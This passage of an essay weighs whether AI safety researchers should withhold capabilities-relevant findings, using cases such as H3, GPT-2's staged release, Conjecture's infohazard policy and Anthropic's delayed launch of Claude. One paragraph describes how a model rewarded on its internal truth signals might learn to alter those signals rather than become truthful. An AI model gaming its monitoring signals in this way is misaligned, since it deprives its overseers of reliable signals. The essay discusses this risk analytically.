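The influence of the induction-heads paper gets harder to establish with each step after Mamba. Nemotron clearly inherits from Mamba, and so at least indirectly from H3. The paper probably influenced Gated DeltaNet, which builds on Mamba-2 and whose developers cared about recall, but only slightly, because Gated DeltaNet's central rule came from elsewhere. The paper may have influenced Kimi K3, but SemiAnalysis traces KDA back through Gated DeltaNet and DeltaNet to linear attention, which is older than the induction-heads paper.

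One small component may have been inherited more directly. Gated DeltaNet and KDA both apply a short convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it, to their queries, keys and values. H3's shifting part did something similar, and Gu and Dao describe it as a standard local convolution that Fu and colleagues had framed as a state space model. However, a Google team had already added short convolutions after the query, key and value projections in Primer, a 2021 model. The team found this design through an automated search, without drawing on a theory of induction heads.

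The benefit of the new layers is easier to measure. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) compares three models with 25 billion parameters on nine benchmarks. The model with full attention in every layer averaged 49.9%. Limiting attention in three-quarters of the layers to the last 128 tokens raised the average to 51.2%, and using Gated DeltaNet in those layers raised it to 53.8%. Restricting attention alone therefore gave about a third of the gain, though the Qwen team cautions that the comparison does not isolate which component causes each improvement. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), replacing Gated DeltaNet with KDA lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 points.

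Moonshot's own figures put a rough upper limit on the effect. *Kimi K3* (Moonshot AI, 2026) estimates that all the company's changes since Kimi K2 together made scaling about 2.5 times as efficient. If software improves tenfold a year, as Ho guessed, that is nearly five months of progress (log 2.5 / log 10 ≈ 0.4 years). Besides KDA, the changes included new connections between layers, a sparser mixture of experts, and better data and training. If KDA contributed a quarter of the gain on a log scale, it accounted for about five weeks of Moonshot's progress. The induction-heads paper deserves credit for only part of that, and only for as long as others would have taken to find similar layers without it.

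A fair estimate for developers who use these layers is therefore days, or at most a few weeks. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, it said the model still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the layers did not put it at the frontier. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Google use similar layers.

### The argument over publishing

The H3 architecture alarmed some people in AI safety soon after it appeared. Their alarm partly prompted Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan to write *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* in 2023. Hobbhahn and Chan worried that basic findings about how networks work often suggest ways to improve them. They found no general answer, and argued that the decision to publish should depend mainly on how much the work helps alignment compared with capabilities.

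Soares took a more cautious position the same year in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. He still supported interpretability research but wanted researchers to keep findings private if they could significantly advance the frontier, which is a narrower rule than MIRI's. To limit the drawbacks of this secrecy, he suggested a network across organisations whose members would share freely and promise not to use what they learned to advance capabilities.

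He had a point that successful interpretability research might also make AI systems more capable. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* reports that Olah, who later led Anthropic's work on induction heads, hoped interpretability would let people design AI systems deliberately instead of by trial and error. Anyone who can design systems that way for safety can probably also do it to make them stronger. H3 is a modest example, since its designers found out what a network was missing and built a part to supply it.

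Other researchers objected to special rules for the field. In the discussion under *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, one commenter replying to Hobbhahn and Chan agreed that people should hold back work they strongly suspect of advancing capabilities, but saw no reason to think interpretability was especially likely to do so. Another commenter preferred to attract researchers through invited workshops rather than open publication, because far more people work on capabilities and they find it easier to make progress.

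The most detailed exchange took place under *Interpretability externalities case study*, a LessWrong post about H3. One critic of open publication argued that any finding could serve either alignment or capabilities, but capabilities would benefit first because they are easier to improve. The critic thought Anthropic's broad exploration of transformers was riskier than research aimed narrowly at what models value. A second commenter disputed the critic's reasoning, arguing that if there are many ways to improve capabilities, one more may add nothing, while a single workable method could matter enormously for a hard problem like alignment.

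The history of H3 fits this reply well. Designers who wanted attention to use less compute could choose from linear attention, gates, sliding windows and the delta rule, none of which depended on Anthropic's work. But the reply supports publishing only if interpretability produces workable methods for alignment, and the critic pointed out that it had produced very few.

Chan argued in the same discussion that no capabilities advance inspired by interpretability had lasted as models grew. He saw this as an example of the "bitter lesson", the idea that designs with extra built-in structure usually lose to simpler ones with more computation. He listed residual connections and layer normalisation among the few exceptions. Three years later, his claim needs qualifying. Mamba-2 layers work in a model with 550 billion parameters, and a related type of layer works in one with 2.8 trillion, so this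 kind of structure did survive scaling. It is much more doubtful that interpretability inspired those layers in any important sense. Chan also warned against taking comfort from a run of failures, because if few such advances succeed, each case gives little evidence, and a single success could have a very large effect.

Another participant thought interpretability was still far from dangerous and that barriers to sharing would harm a young academic field. Outsiders' later tests of induction heads support this. If Anthropic had kept the paper private, it would have lost some of that work, while the H3 team could still have started from associative recall. Soares's narrower rule might well have allowed publication, because the paper explained how existing transformers learn from their input and proposed no new design. A reviewer in early 2022 would have had little reason to expect it to advance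 the frontier.

### Interpretability in training

Interpretability can also affect capabilities more directly, when developers use what they find inside a model to change how they train it. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* sets out the company's aim of moving from unreliable AI to "intentionally designed systems". In early 2026 a Goodfire team reported training the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 with rewards based on the model's internal signals of whether a claim was true. The trained model was 58% less likely to make things up, and its scores on standard benchmarks held steady.

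Helena Casademunt and colleagues used a similar idea in 2025 to prevent a model from learning unintended behavior. A model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, sometimes starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. The team found directions in the network's internal numbers that corresponded to unwanted concepts and blocked them during fine-tuning. This cut harmful answers by a factor of ten without making the model worse at the task it was learning.

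Like RLHF, both methods mainly change a model's behaviour and don't make it much better at mathematics or programming. Companies still have a commercial reason to adopt them, because a chatbot that invents fewer facts is worth more to its owner. The Goodfire method also carries the risk that Korbak and colleagues described for chains of thought. A model rewarded according to an internal signal may learn to change the signal without becoming more truthful, which would make the signal less useful for monitoring.

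In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford credits long study of attention with "numerous fundamental improvements". He cites work on attention sinks (tokens that attract a lot of attention for no obvious reason) and on unusually large values inside networks. He counts informal analysis by engineers as interpretability. On that definition the field has advanced capabilities, but much of the work is ordinary engineering that companies would do for their own reasons, so a secrecy rule among alignment researchers would not affect it.

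## Models and ideas held back by safety-minded developers

MIRI never had a frontier model to withhold, only ideas that others might have found useful. Some developers who worried about AI did have such models, or worked closely with them. Their secrecy is easier to judge where the dates are public, because we can check how long it took someone else to produce much the same thing. That time is roughly the longest delay that withholding the work could have caused.

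### GPT-2's staged release

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, it published a paper but withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset. It explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online or automate spam and phishing. Unlike MIRI, OpenAI was worried about people abusing a finished tool, and it told other laboratories a good deal about how to build one. It also admitted that some researchers could reproduce the results.

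OpenAI then released larger versions over nearly nine months. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate how credible the models' text was.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Credibility, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 14 | 124 million | 8% | |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August 20 | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November 5 | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

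Other people were copying the full model well before November. In June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said he had trained a version of the same size and planned to release it. He used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, but his copy turned out to be far worse. In *Addendum*, he reported that its perplexity on a test of predicting the last word of a passage was 109.47, against 8.63 for GPT-2. He doubted it wrote even as well as the smallest version OpenAI had released. After hearing from OpenAI and from Buck Shlegeris, who was then at MIRI, Leahy kept the model private. He described this as mostly symbolic, a way to establish cooperation before someone made a copy that worked.

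In August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling, put online a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of OpenAI's GPT-2 that they had trained. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model that other researchers had built to study fake news, and got perplexities close to OpenAI's on most datasets. *OpenGPT-2* estimates that the computing, which Google provided, was worth about $50,000. Although OpenAI's staged release lasted nine months, it kept a model of this size and quality from the public for only about six.

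Even those six months depended partly on other developers' restraint. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained its own larger version. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, chose not to release a large GPT-2 model, and the teams behind Grover and a similar model from the startup AI21 Labs at first released only smaller versions. OpenAI's example seems to have influenced at least some of them.

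OpenAI used the time to have four outside institutions study GPT-2. One of them, the Middlebury Institute, showed that misuse was possible by fine-tuning the model to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. By November, OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no code, instructions or real cases. Its full account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), also describes discussion on forums but no direct misuse.

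This could mean that the staged release worked or that the model was never very dangerous. Readers found the half-size version's text almost as credible as the full model's, and that version had been public for 11 weeks without any abuse that OpenAI could detect. This suggests the danger was small, although OpenAI acknowledged that it could not see everything, and 11 weeks is a short time to organise a disinformation campaign.

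Withholding the model also hindered work on defenses. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that it had slowed this work more than it had slowed replication. He had an interest in saying so, because he had made a copy himself, but his argument was reasonable. Grover's developers had found that models which generate fake text are also among the best tools for detecting it, and only OpenAI's chosen partners could study the full GPT-2. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, but the company considered it too unreliable to use alone.

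A staged release also requires good security. In 2022, Stability AI let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion online before releasing the weights, the trained parameters needed to run the model independently. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked after 12 days.

### What EleutherAI kept to itself

In 2020 Leahy helped start EleutherAI, a volunteer group that wanted to build an open equivalent of GPT-3. Leahy has said that the group delayed or never released several discoveries because they might speed up AI, though many people assumed it published everything. He also said it would not have released a model that advanced the frontier. He thought the group had shown remarkable restraint for an open community, but conceded that such a community has limited ability to contain information.

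He did not say what the discoveries were. They may have been valuable, or every large laboratory may already have known them. Without a description or a date, nobody outside the group can check whether the same ideas appeared elsewhere, so it is impossible to judge what this secrecy achieved.

The promise not to release a frontier model probably did little to restrict EleutherAI. Its largest model of that period, GPT-NeoX-20B, came out in February 2022, 21 months after GPT-3, with about a ninth as many parameters. The group did not have enough computing power to train a frontier model, so it did not have to decide whether to release one, as OpenAI had with GPT-2.

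### Conjecture's written rules

Leahy's next organisation was Conjecture, which later warned against accelerating AI. He said it took a stricter approach partly because information had been hard to contain at EleutherAI. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy*, published on July 29, 2022, covers code, techniques and theories that could make networks train faster. It also forbids staff to reveal that Conjecture is using, or is even interested in, a technique that others have already published, since this could draw attention to it.

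The policy has three levels of disclosure:

- **Secret:** only people on a written list may know about the project.
- **Private:** members of certain groups may know, such as Conjecture's staff or another alignment organisation, but nobody may publish the information or post it on a forum.
- **Public:** staff may tell anyone, though they should still use discretion.

Leahy was the "infohazard coordinator", with access to every secret and private project, and three colleagues were named in order as his successors. Anyone could ask him to make a new project secret, and he had to justify a refusal. Any project that might conceivably advance capabilities was supposed to start out secret. Anyone who leaked deliberately, including a senior manager, was to be dismissed, but the policy was lenient towards mistakes so that people would report them.

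Conjecture restricted information even among its own staff because the risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of people who know. If each person has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that nobody leaks is 77% with five people (0.95⁵) but only 21% with 30 (0.95³⁰).

Similar arithmetic makes release difficult. To move a project from secret to private, the coordinator and every member of the project had to agree. To make it public, every member had to agree again, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders had to approve. Conjecture was considering Yudkowsky, Christiano, Evan Hubinger and the alignment researcher John Wentworth as these outsiders. If a project has five members, and each of them and the coordinator independently has a 90% chance of approving the first step, all six will approve only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). This estimate is too pessimistic because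 colleagues discuss such decisions and persuade one another, but a single cautious person could still block a release.

A reason to accept that bias is the "unilateralist's curse", discussed in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a review by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues of how AI laboratories and other fields handle dangerous information. When any one of several groups can take a risky step alone, the least cautious group tends to determine what happens. Conjecture's rule gives that power to the most cautious person instead. This makes sense if most releases are dangerous, but not if most are harmless and useful. According to the policy itself, 99% of ideas are not solutions, and all their value comes from sharing them.

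The policy is better in two ways than what former staff have described at MIRI. Outsiders had a formal role in release decisions, so the researchers were not the only judges of their own work. Staff could also say they were working on something secret, as long as they said nothing more, which is close to what Jessica Taylor thought MIRI should have allowed.

Conjecture's secrecy policy had drawbacks. Staff were supposed to share secret and private information by word of mouth where possible, which left little written record for anyone to learn from later. One reader warned that a busy coordinator could delay a project for months while its members waited for permission to consult someone helpful. Conjecture recognised that secrecy could isolate people, especially in a young company where many employees' friends were also their colleagues. Beren Millidge, who had worked there, later criticised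 secrecy norms in alignment research.

As with EleutherAI, it is impossible to tell what the secrecy achieved. Conjecture's policy describes how it would classify its projects but does not list the ones it made secret, so there is no starting date for measuring how long any rediscovery took.

### Claude before ChatGPT

Anthropic held back the first version of Claude, a model that might have become famous. In its March 2023 statement "Core Views on AI Safety", the company said it had trained the model in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research. It began to offer Claude more widely once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. The company also said it rarely published capabilities research because it did not want to speed up AI progress. Wasil and colleagues contrast this policy with the field's tradition of openness.

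Anthropic trained Claude six to nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, but launched it on March 14, 2023, about 10 to 12 months after training. Early users thought Claude and ChatGPT were about equally good at conversation. However, the spring 2022 version of Claude may have been weaker than the later one they used, so the gap between comparable systems could have been shorter.

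The delay did not keep the underlying method secret. In April 2022 Anthropic published a paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant with RLHF, along with much of its human preference data. OpenAI had described InstructGPT the month before. Competitors could read how to build such a chatbot, but they had not yet seen how much the public would want one. Much of ChatGPT's effect on the pace of AI came through attention and investment, so the demonstration of public demand that Anthropic withheld probably mattered more than the method it published.

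The formula used earlier for ChatGPT gives a rough idea of what this was worth. Suppose that releasing Claude in mid-2022 would have started the same boom half a year sooner. If investment then rose by 2% to 5%, and each 1% of extra investment sped up progress by 0.4%, the gain would have been

52 × (0.02 to 0.05) × 0.4 × 0.5 ≈ 0.2 to 0.5 weeks.

By this estimate, Anthropic delayed AGI by one and a half to four days. If the new money counted for three to five times as much as existing spending, as Oliver Habryka argued, the delay could have been as long as two and a half weeks. It could also have been close to zero, because Anthropic was little known in 2022 and might have launched Claude without attracting much attention.

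Anthropic gave up the chance to be first, and OpenAI became the company that most people associated with chatbots. Dario Amodei told *Time* magazine in 2024 that he suspected the decision to hold back had been right but did not think it was clear-cut. The decision is hard to judge partly because nobody knows whether a more cautious company in the lead would have calmed the race or started it earlier.

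The restraint was also temporary. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it said beat GPT-4 on most common benchmarks, and by 2026 the company was competing with OpenAI to offer the most capable public model. A company that has to raise billions of dollars from investors can delay one product but would find it hard to stay behind the frontier indefinitely.

### How quickly rivals caught up with GPT-3

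The spread of models like GPT-3 offers a way to check these gaps. For Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier spent about 500 hours studying nine models and interviewed or corresponded with about 30 experts. He wanted to know how long other developers took to match GPT-3 after OpenAI published it in May 2020, and what held them back.

DeepMind had Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, within seven months. Researchers outside the large companies waited 23 months for Meta's OPT-175B, the first equally good model whose weights they could obtain, and they had to apply for them. Smaller developers lacked computing power and experienced engineers. Google and DeepMind had plenty of both, and Cottier concluded that they had mainly lacked the insight that such models were useful and that larger ones would predictably be better. They gained this insight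 from the publicity about GPT-3, which he ranked as the factor that most sped up the development of similar models, ahead of donated computing and free software.

Keeping a model's weights private mostly holds back people who could not train the model themselves. It does little to slow a rich competitor, who needs only to learn that the approach works. OpenAI withheld GPT-2's weights but published impressive samples of its writing, so withholding them would not have slowed such a competitor much. Anthropic's delay did more to slow rich competitors, and Conjecture's rule against revealing interest in a technique would too.

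Cottier also estimated that the lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B by about two months, but Meta's OPT-175B by only about two weeks. OpenAI did publish the settings it used to train GPT-3, and copying them may have saved EleutherAI a month.

Cottier estimated that if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor the scaling laws, it would have taken about six months for someone else to discover one or the other, with a 90% confidence interval of 1 to 18 months. He relied heavily on judgement and on cases from a single field, so the six-month estimate is not very reliable, but it is similar to the gaps for GPT-2 and Claude.

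| Withheld | Developer | Time until others had something similar |
|---|---|---|
| Full GPT-2 | OpenAI | about 6 months, to a public copy |
| First Claude | Anthropic | 6 to 9 months, to ChatGPT |
| GPT-3's weights | OpenAI | 7 months for DeepMind, 23 months for outside researchers |
| Some discoveries | EleutherAI | unknown |
| Secret projects | Conjecture | unknown |

The gap between o1 and R1 was shorter still, at a little over four months. Developers have sometimes delayed papers as well. Cottier estimated that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months sooner, and that DeepMind could have published the Gopher paper nine months sooner. Both companies seem to have waited partly to limit access to a powerful model. Cottier thought the delays had significantly slowed the spread of such models, but he did not estimate by how much.

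Keeping a modest improvement secret for six months gains little time, about nine days for the 5% improvement in the earlier example. The secrecy could be far more useful to the company itself, which can use those six months to test a model or improve its defences.

These gaps probably understate how long others would take to rediscover MIRI's theory. Several wealthy companies were already working on large language models, while almost nobody else was looking for a replacement for gradient descent. The sample is also biased toward short gaps, because a gap can be measured only after someone else finds the same thing, so the table omits any secret that nobody has rediscovered.

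### Alignment findings that companies may be unable to publish

By 2026 most frontier developers routinely kept their training methods private, and this may extend to alignment research. In May, the alignment researcher Daniel Tan suggested in *Notes* (Tan, 2026) that laboratories probably have an "internal warehouse" of alignment science that they can never publish because it is too close to commercial secrets, such as the details of post-training. He thought this might be why Anthropic had said so little in a recent post about how it shapes Claude's motivations. He presented this as a guess, and a company might write a short post for many other reasons.

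Companies and their employees have confirmed parts of the mechanism that Tan describes. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the training method, citing both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told *The Verge* that competition was the more important reason at the time. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, from interviews with current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. OpenAI also hid o1's raw reasoning partly for competitive reasons.

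These statements make it likely that some useful alignment findings remain unpublished, but they concern research and training methods in general and do not show how many such findings there are or how important they are. Frontier companies publish a good deal of alignment research, including unflattering studies of their own models. They are more likely to leave out the details another developer would need to reproduce a result, such as the training data, the rewards and the order of the training stages. In post-training, the methods for making a model honest can largely overlap with those for making it a better product.

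Outsiders can't easily tell this kind of secrecy from MIRI's. Rethink Priorities listed several incentives for a laboratory to publish less: keeping a technical lead, protecting intellectual property, avoiding regulation, and preventing misuse and the bad publicity that comes with it. Staying silent serves all of these aims, and a company can truthfully cite the last without mentioning the others. In late 2022 Cottier gave a 70% chance that the three leading developers would become more closed, and the GPT-4 report came out a few months later.

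Withholding probably does more harm in this case than it did in MIRI's, because few outsiders seemed to be using MIRI's work. A method that reliably stops a frontier model from deceiving its users would be immediately useful to every other company with a similar model, and the public would be safer if all of them had it. Competitors raced to match GPT-3 and o1 because those models were visibly impressive. They would have less reason to look for a safety method they had never heard of, though they might still find it within months, as they did with other advances.

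Wasil and colleagues propose that laboratories use review boards to assess the catastrophic risks of releasing a result, and store unpublished findings in private, time-stamped repositories. Researchers could then prove later that they had been first, which would remove one incentive to publish early. The time stamps would also make it possible to measure how long the rest of the field took to find the same thing, which nobody can do for the work that EleutherAI and Conjecture withheld.

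## The case for continued secrecy if a later advance depends on theory

Some alignment researchers still withhold ideas because they expect the decisive advance to come from a kind of AI that nobody has built yet. Frontier developers have made little use of the theory of agency over the past eight years, but if these researchers are right, that is only weak evidence that the theory is safe to publish.

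### Millidge's objection to secrecy

Beren Millidge entered alignment research believing in secrecy and turned against it after seeing how it worked in practice, including at Conjecture, with its formal secrecy policy. Millidge (2023), in *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes*, argues that researchers should call an idea hazardous only if they have strong empirical evidence that it meets four conditions:

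- It advances capabilities substantially, by more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.
- It works on real machine-learning systems at scale.
- The machine-learning community does not already know about it.
- It has no implications for safety, so publishing it would help only capabilities.

He would still keep quiet about a technique that made training 100 times faster. But he complains that people who withhold ideas rarely find out whether the ideas are any good. He often heard about a supposedly dangerous idea and later learned that it had been in the public literature for years, with mixed results. Someone who doesn't intend to use an idea has little reason to search the literature for it. Claiming to have dangerous knowledge also brings status, and nobody can refute the claim without seeing the idea.

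One commenter on the essay had heard that people at Conjecture thought of chain-of-thought prompting and kept it secret because they considered it too hazardous to share. The story is second-hand, but if true it would fit Millidge's account, because GPT-3 users had been discussing the technique publicly since 2020.

Millidge also thinks secrecy rests on a false picture of science, in which a lone genius solves the problem. Einstein was a patent clerk and could not have contributed if physicists had shared their theories only with professors at a few elite universities. Millidge argues that secrecy hurts alignment research more than capabilities research, because the capabilities field is much larger, shares its results freely and gets quicker feedback from experiments. A small circle of trusted reviewers would not solve this, because the reviewers would be overloaded and most future insights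 will come from people outside the circle.

His conditions for secrecy would have allowed the publication of almost every paper that plausibly sped up AI. RLHF, process supervision and the work on induction heads all had implications for safety. The scaling laws come closest to meeting the conditions, but even they had a safety purpose. The second condition would also require a cautious researcher to build and test a dangerous idea at scale before being allowed to keep it secret.

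### Aircraft and rockets

In what appears to be his reply to the essay, Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies how future AI might resemble the brain, accepts Millidge's experience but rejects the conditions as a general rule. He asks the reader to imagine a world with modern aircraft but no rockets. Early rockets would perform far worse than aircraft, and for a long time they would not work at all, because they need parts that nobody has invented yet, such as rocket fuel. The inventor of the fuel would have made important progress without improving any aircraft, so the fuel would not count as hazardous under Millidge's second condition.

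Byrnes applies this to theoretical neuroscience. A full understanding of the human brain would be a recipe for very powerful AI, so working out any piece of it is a step toward such AI, even if the piece does nothing impressive alone. He therefore thinks the most hazardous AI research is done by obscure theorists whose models don't do much.

Some invented numbers show how little a failed test would tell us in such a case. Suppose that 5% of theories will become part of a later kind of AI. Each of these has a 2% chance of improving today's systems, and every other theory has a 1% chance. If a theory fails to improve today's systems, the probability that it will matter later is

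(0.05 × 0.98) / (0.05 × 0.98 + 0.95 × 0.99) ≈ 0.0495.

The 5% probability that a later advance depends on theory has hardly changed, but it was an assumption, and the argument gives no reason to choose it over 0.05%. Anyone can claim that a useless idea would speed up AI development, so a case for secrecy needs an independent reason to think a particular theory is on the path to powerful AI. There is such a reason for neuroscience, because brains work, but much less reason for MIRI's theory, since nobody has shown that any working mind uses logical induction or reflective oracles.

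In his reply, Byrnes does not recommend hiding everything. He points out that someone has probably proposed the next paradigm already, without convincing many people. An unknown person who names it correctly does little harm, but a famous researcher's lecture or working code might do a lot. MIRI falls between these cases because its readership was small but included people at leading laboratories.

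Byrnes also suggests asking whether capabilities researchers will find and publish an idea anyway before AI becomes very powerful. If they will, an alignment researcher can work on something else until then. The researcher loses little by waiting if there is other useful work to do, and nothing if the idea is wrong. Conjecture had warned against the argument that publishing does little harm when others will soon publish the same thing. Byrnes uses the same premise to argue that waiting does little harm. His advice is less helpful for ideas that nobody else would find for decades, and secrecy could matter most for those ideas.

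### Byrnes's expected breakthrough

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) expects a new paradigm because he thinks there is a fairly simple core of intelligence that language models lack. His evidence is the human cortex, which seems to run much the same learning algorithm throughout and whose design has to fit in a small genome. That one design let people invent farming, science and rockets without any change to the brain.

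He worries about small leaks because of his estimates. He guesses that a human-level system of this kind could be trained on something like one consumer gaming GPU. Once it did anything impressive, he would expect superintelligence within two years, after at most 30 person-years of further research. He expects most of the difficulty to come earlier, while the approach still looks irrelevant.

Byrnes finds some support in the history of language models. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he uses experiments by Gundlach and colleagues to estimate that, apart from the transformer, better core algorithms have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He infers that once researchers have the right basic idea, they soon get close to the best it allows. If so, anyone who learned a leaked core idea would have little left to work out. He doesn't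 consider the analogy strong evidence, and the estimate excludes gains from better data and reinforcement learning.

An obvious objection is that someone would already have found such a profitable idea. Byrnes replies that people took a surprisingly long time to put wheels on suitcases, and that the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, had gone unproved despite a $1 million prize. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it in November 2026 with the company's AI, Claude. The proof supports Byrnes's point that a solution can exist long before anyone finds it. It also weakens his view of language models, which he expected to remain research aids comparable to a search engine or a programming library.

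He was still predicting a plateau at the end of 2025. In *My AGI safety research*, he wrote that language models had not plateaued yet, "But any day now, right?" They kept improving through 2026. That makes it more likely that language models will lead to very powerful AI before another paradigm does, or help to find the next one, though it does not rule out a better paradigm.

Even on Byrnes's assumptions, secrecy has serious drawbacks. If people did not know how the new AI worked, the public could not assess the danger and few researchers could work on aligning it. But he expects that the jump to superintelligence would be even more sudden if that knowledge spread. He thinks excellent secrecy and a large lead might allow months of caution, but not years.

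He is a leading proponent of the new-paradigm argument, but in practice he publishes a great deal of theory about how to align the new paradigm, which is close to the opposite of nondisclosure by default. He expects that the developers of brain-like AI will need a reward function, the part of the program that determines what the system learns to pursue, and he hopes they will find a good literature on the subject when they look. He has also turned his 15-part introduction to the problem into a 200-page document that academics can cite.

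### Leake's call to stop publishing

Tamsin Leake, another alignment researcher, wants people to stop publishing ideas about AI almost entirely and share them only with trusted alignment researchers. Leake argues that alignment research has to succeed before capabilities research does, so a publication is harmful if it helps capabilities more. Leake thinks almost all publications do, because there are more capabilities researchers, they have more funding, and alignment needs more work in which each step depends on the last. In Leake's view, even a small net benefit to capabilities is bad.

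Leake is right to compare the two speeds, but whether publishing helps depends on how much it changes each of them. Suppose alignment will take ten years and dangerous AI will arrive in nine. If publishing makes alignment research 20% faster and capabilities research 1% faster, alignment will take 8.3 years and dangerous AI 8.9, so alignment will be finished in time. If publishing makes them 2% and 5% faster, alignment will take 9.8 years and dangerous AI 8.6, so the gap widens from 1 year to about 1.2.

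RLHF is a better example of Leake's claim than MIRI's published theorems, which contributed almost nothing to capabilities. Leake concedes that there is no good system for sharing research privately and suggests that people keep their ideas to themselves until one exists. Researchers who did this would face the problem Millidge described, because nobody could tell them that an idea was old or wrong.

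### Could one theorist matter that much?

Some readers of Millidge's essay thought he had underrated individual discoveries. One argued that most scientific work consists of applying a few compact ideas, which a small group can produce. Another replied that applying an idea can be the hardest part, and that steelmaking and deep learning both advanced far ahead of their theory. They and others discussed, as a test case, Claude Shannon, the Bell Labs researcher who published his theory of information in 1948.

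Suppose a telegraph line flips 1% of the bits sent through it. A simple remedy is to send every bit three times and go with the majority. A message of 1,000 bits then takes 3,000, and about one message in four still contains an error. Shannon proved that every channel has a capacity, and that a sender who stays below it can make errors as rare as they like. For this line, with p = 0.01, the capacity per bit sent is

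C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) ≈ 0.92.

With clever enough coding, a long message needs only about 9% more bits than it contains. The same measure applies to speech, text and pictures.

Shannon's defender in the discussion said that nobody else was close to Shannon's central results, and that engineers before Shannon assumed that different kinds of information needed different kinds of channel. By contrast, the transistor's inventors at Bell Labs worried that a university group might invent it first. The defender also noted that Richard Hamming, who invented the first efficient error-correcting code, shared an office with Shannon.

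A sceptic replied that digital computers would soon have led someone else to such codes. Hamming's code uses seven bits to protect four, while sending the four bits twice, with a check bit for each copy, takes ten. The sceptic thought this 30% saving would matter little while hardware costs were halving every two or three years.

The disagreement was about whether other people could see that there was a problem to solve. Many groups were trying to build something like a transistor, but few engineers suspected that there was a general theory of communication to look for. This partly supports MIRI's fear, because deconfusion is meant to produce questions that others have not learned to ask. Shannon's example shows that one theorist can matter, but it doesn't make it likely that any particular institute has found an idea as important as his. His theory also took a long time to become fully useful,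 since engineers did not have practical codes that came close to his limit until the 1990s.

### When AI can test obscure theory

Obscurity has protected most theory until now, because few people read it and fewer try to use it. AI systems that do research could weaken this protection by reading neglected papers and testing the ideas in them.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of those in writing code that serves models. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. If testing one obscure idea took five days at that rate, a company could test 1,000 for $12 million, excluding any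 large training runs.

Koray Kavukcuoglu's November interview also suggests that AI is taking on more of this work at Google. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026), agents already control part of the computing used to develop the next Gemini models. Agents with their own computing budget could test an idea that no human had thought worth testing. But controlling some of the computing does not mean they choose the main research directions, and Google's October safety report found no significant overall acceleration.

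Cheap labour helps only if it is also inexpensive to tell good ideas from bad ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that many past improvements to language models helped more at larger scale, so a small test could miss them. A necessary part of the system Byrnes envisions might fail at any scale until the other parts existed, so agents could run thousands of tests and discard it every time. However, if the finished system needs as little computing as Byrnes thinks, agents could also test many combinations of parts at little expense, which people have rarely had the patience to do.

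### When AI can rediscover withheld theory

If AI agents can produce new theory as well as test it, they may soon find whatever MIRI withheld, and keeping it private would gain little time.

Both effects fit into the earlier calculation for unusual research, which assumed a 2% chance of a 20% speed-up and a delay of ten years. The table keeps the speed-up at 20% and changes the chance and the delay. The chance now also depends on whether anyone tries the idea.

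| What AI agents can do | Chance that a published idea gets used | Months until rediscovery | Expected gain from publishing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2% | 120 | 0.48 months |
| Test published theory | 20% | 120 | 4.8 months |
| Rediscover withheld theory | 2% | 12 | 0.05 months |
| Both | 20% | 12 | 0.48 months |

Secrecy could delay progress by as much as publishing would speed it up. This effect rises tenfold if agents are good only at following up other people's ideas, falls tenfold if they are good only at having their own, and stays the same if both abilities change equally. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that faster AI research is not in itself an argument for or against secrecy. An idea might also give a much larger speed-up once agents can develop it. If Byrnes's 30 person-years of work could be split perfectly among 1,000 agents working at human speed, it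 would take 11 days.

So far, the evidence seems to fit the second row best. OpenAI's figures cover tasks that someone had already chosen and described. The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859, and a computer could check every step of the proof, so Claude had a clear question and a reliable test. Alpöge also guided the approach for much of the work. A theory like Shannon's is harder to reach this way, because its author first has to notice that there is something to explain.

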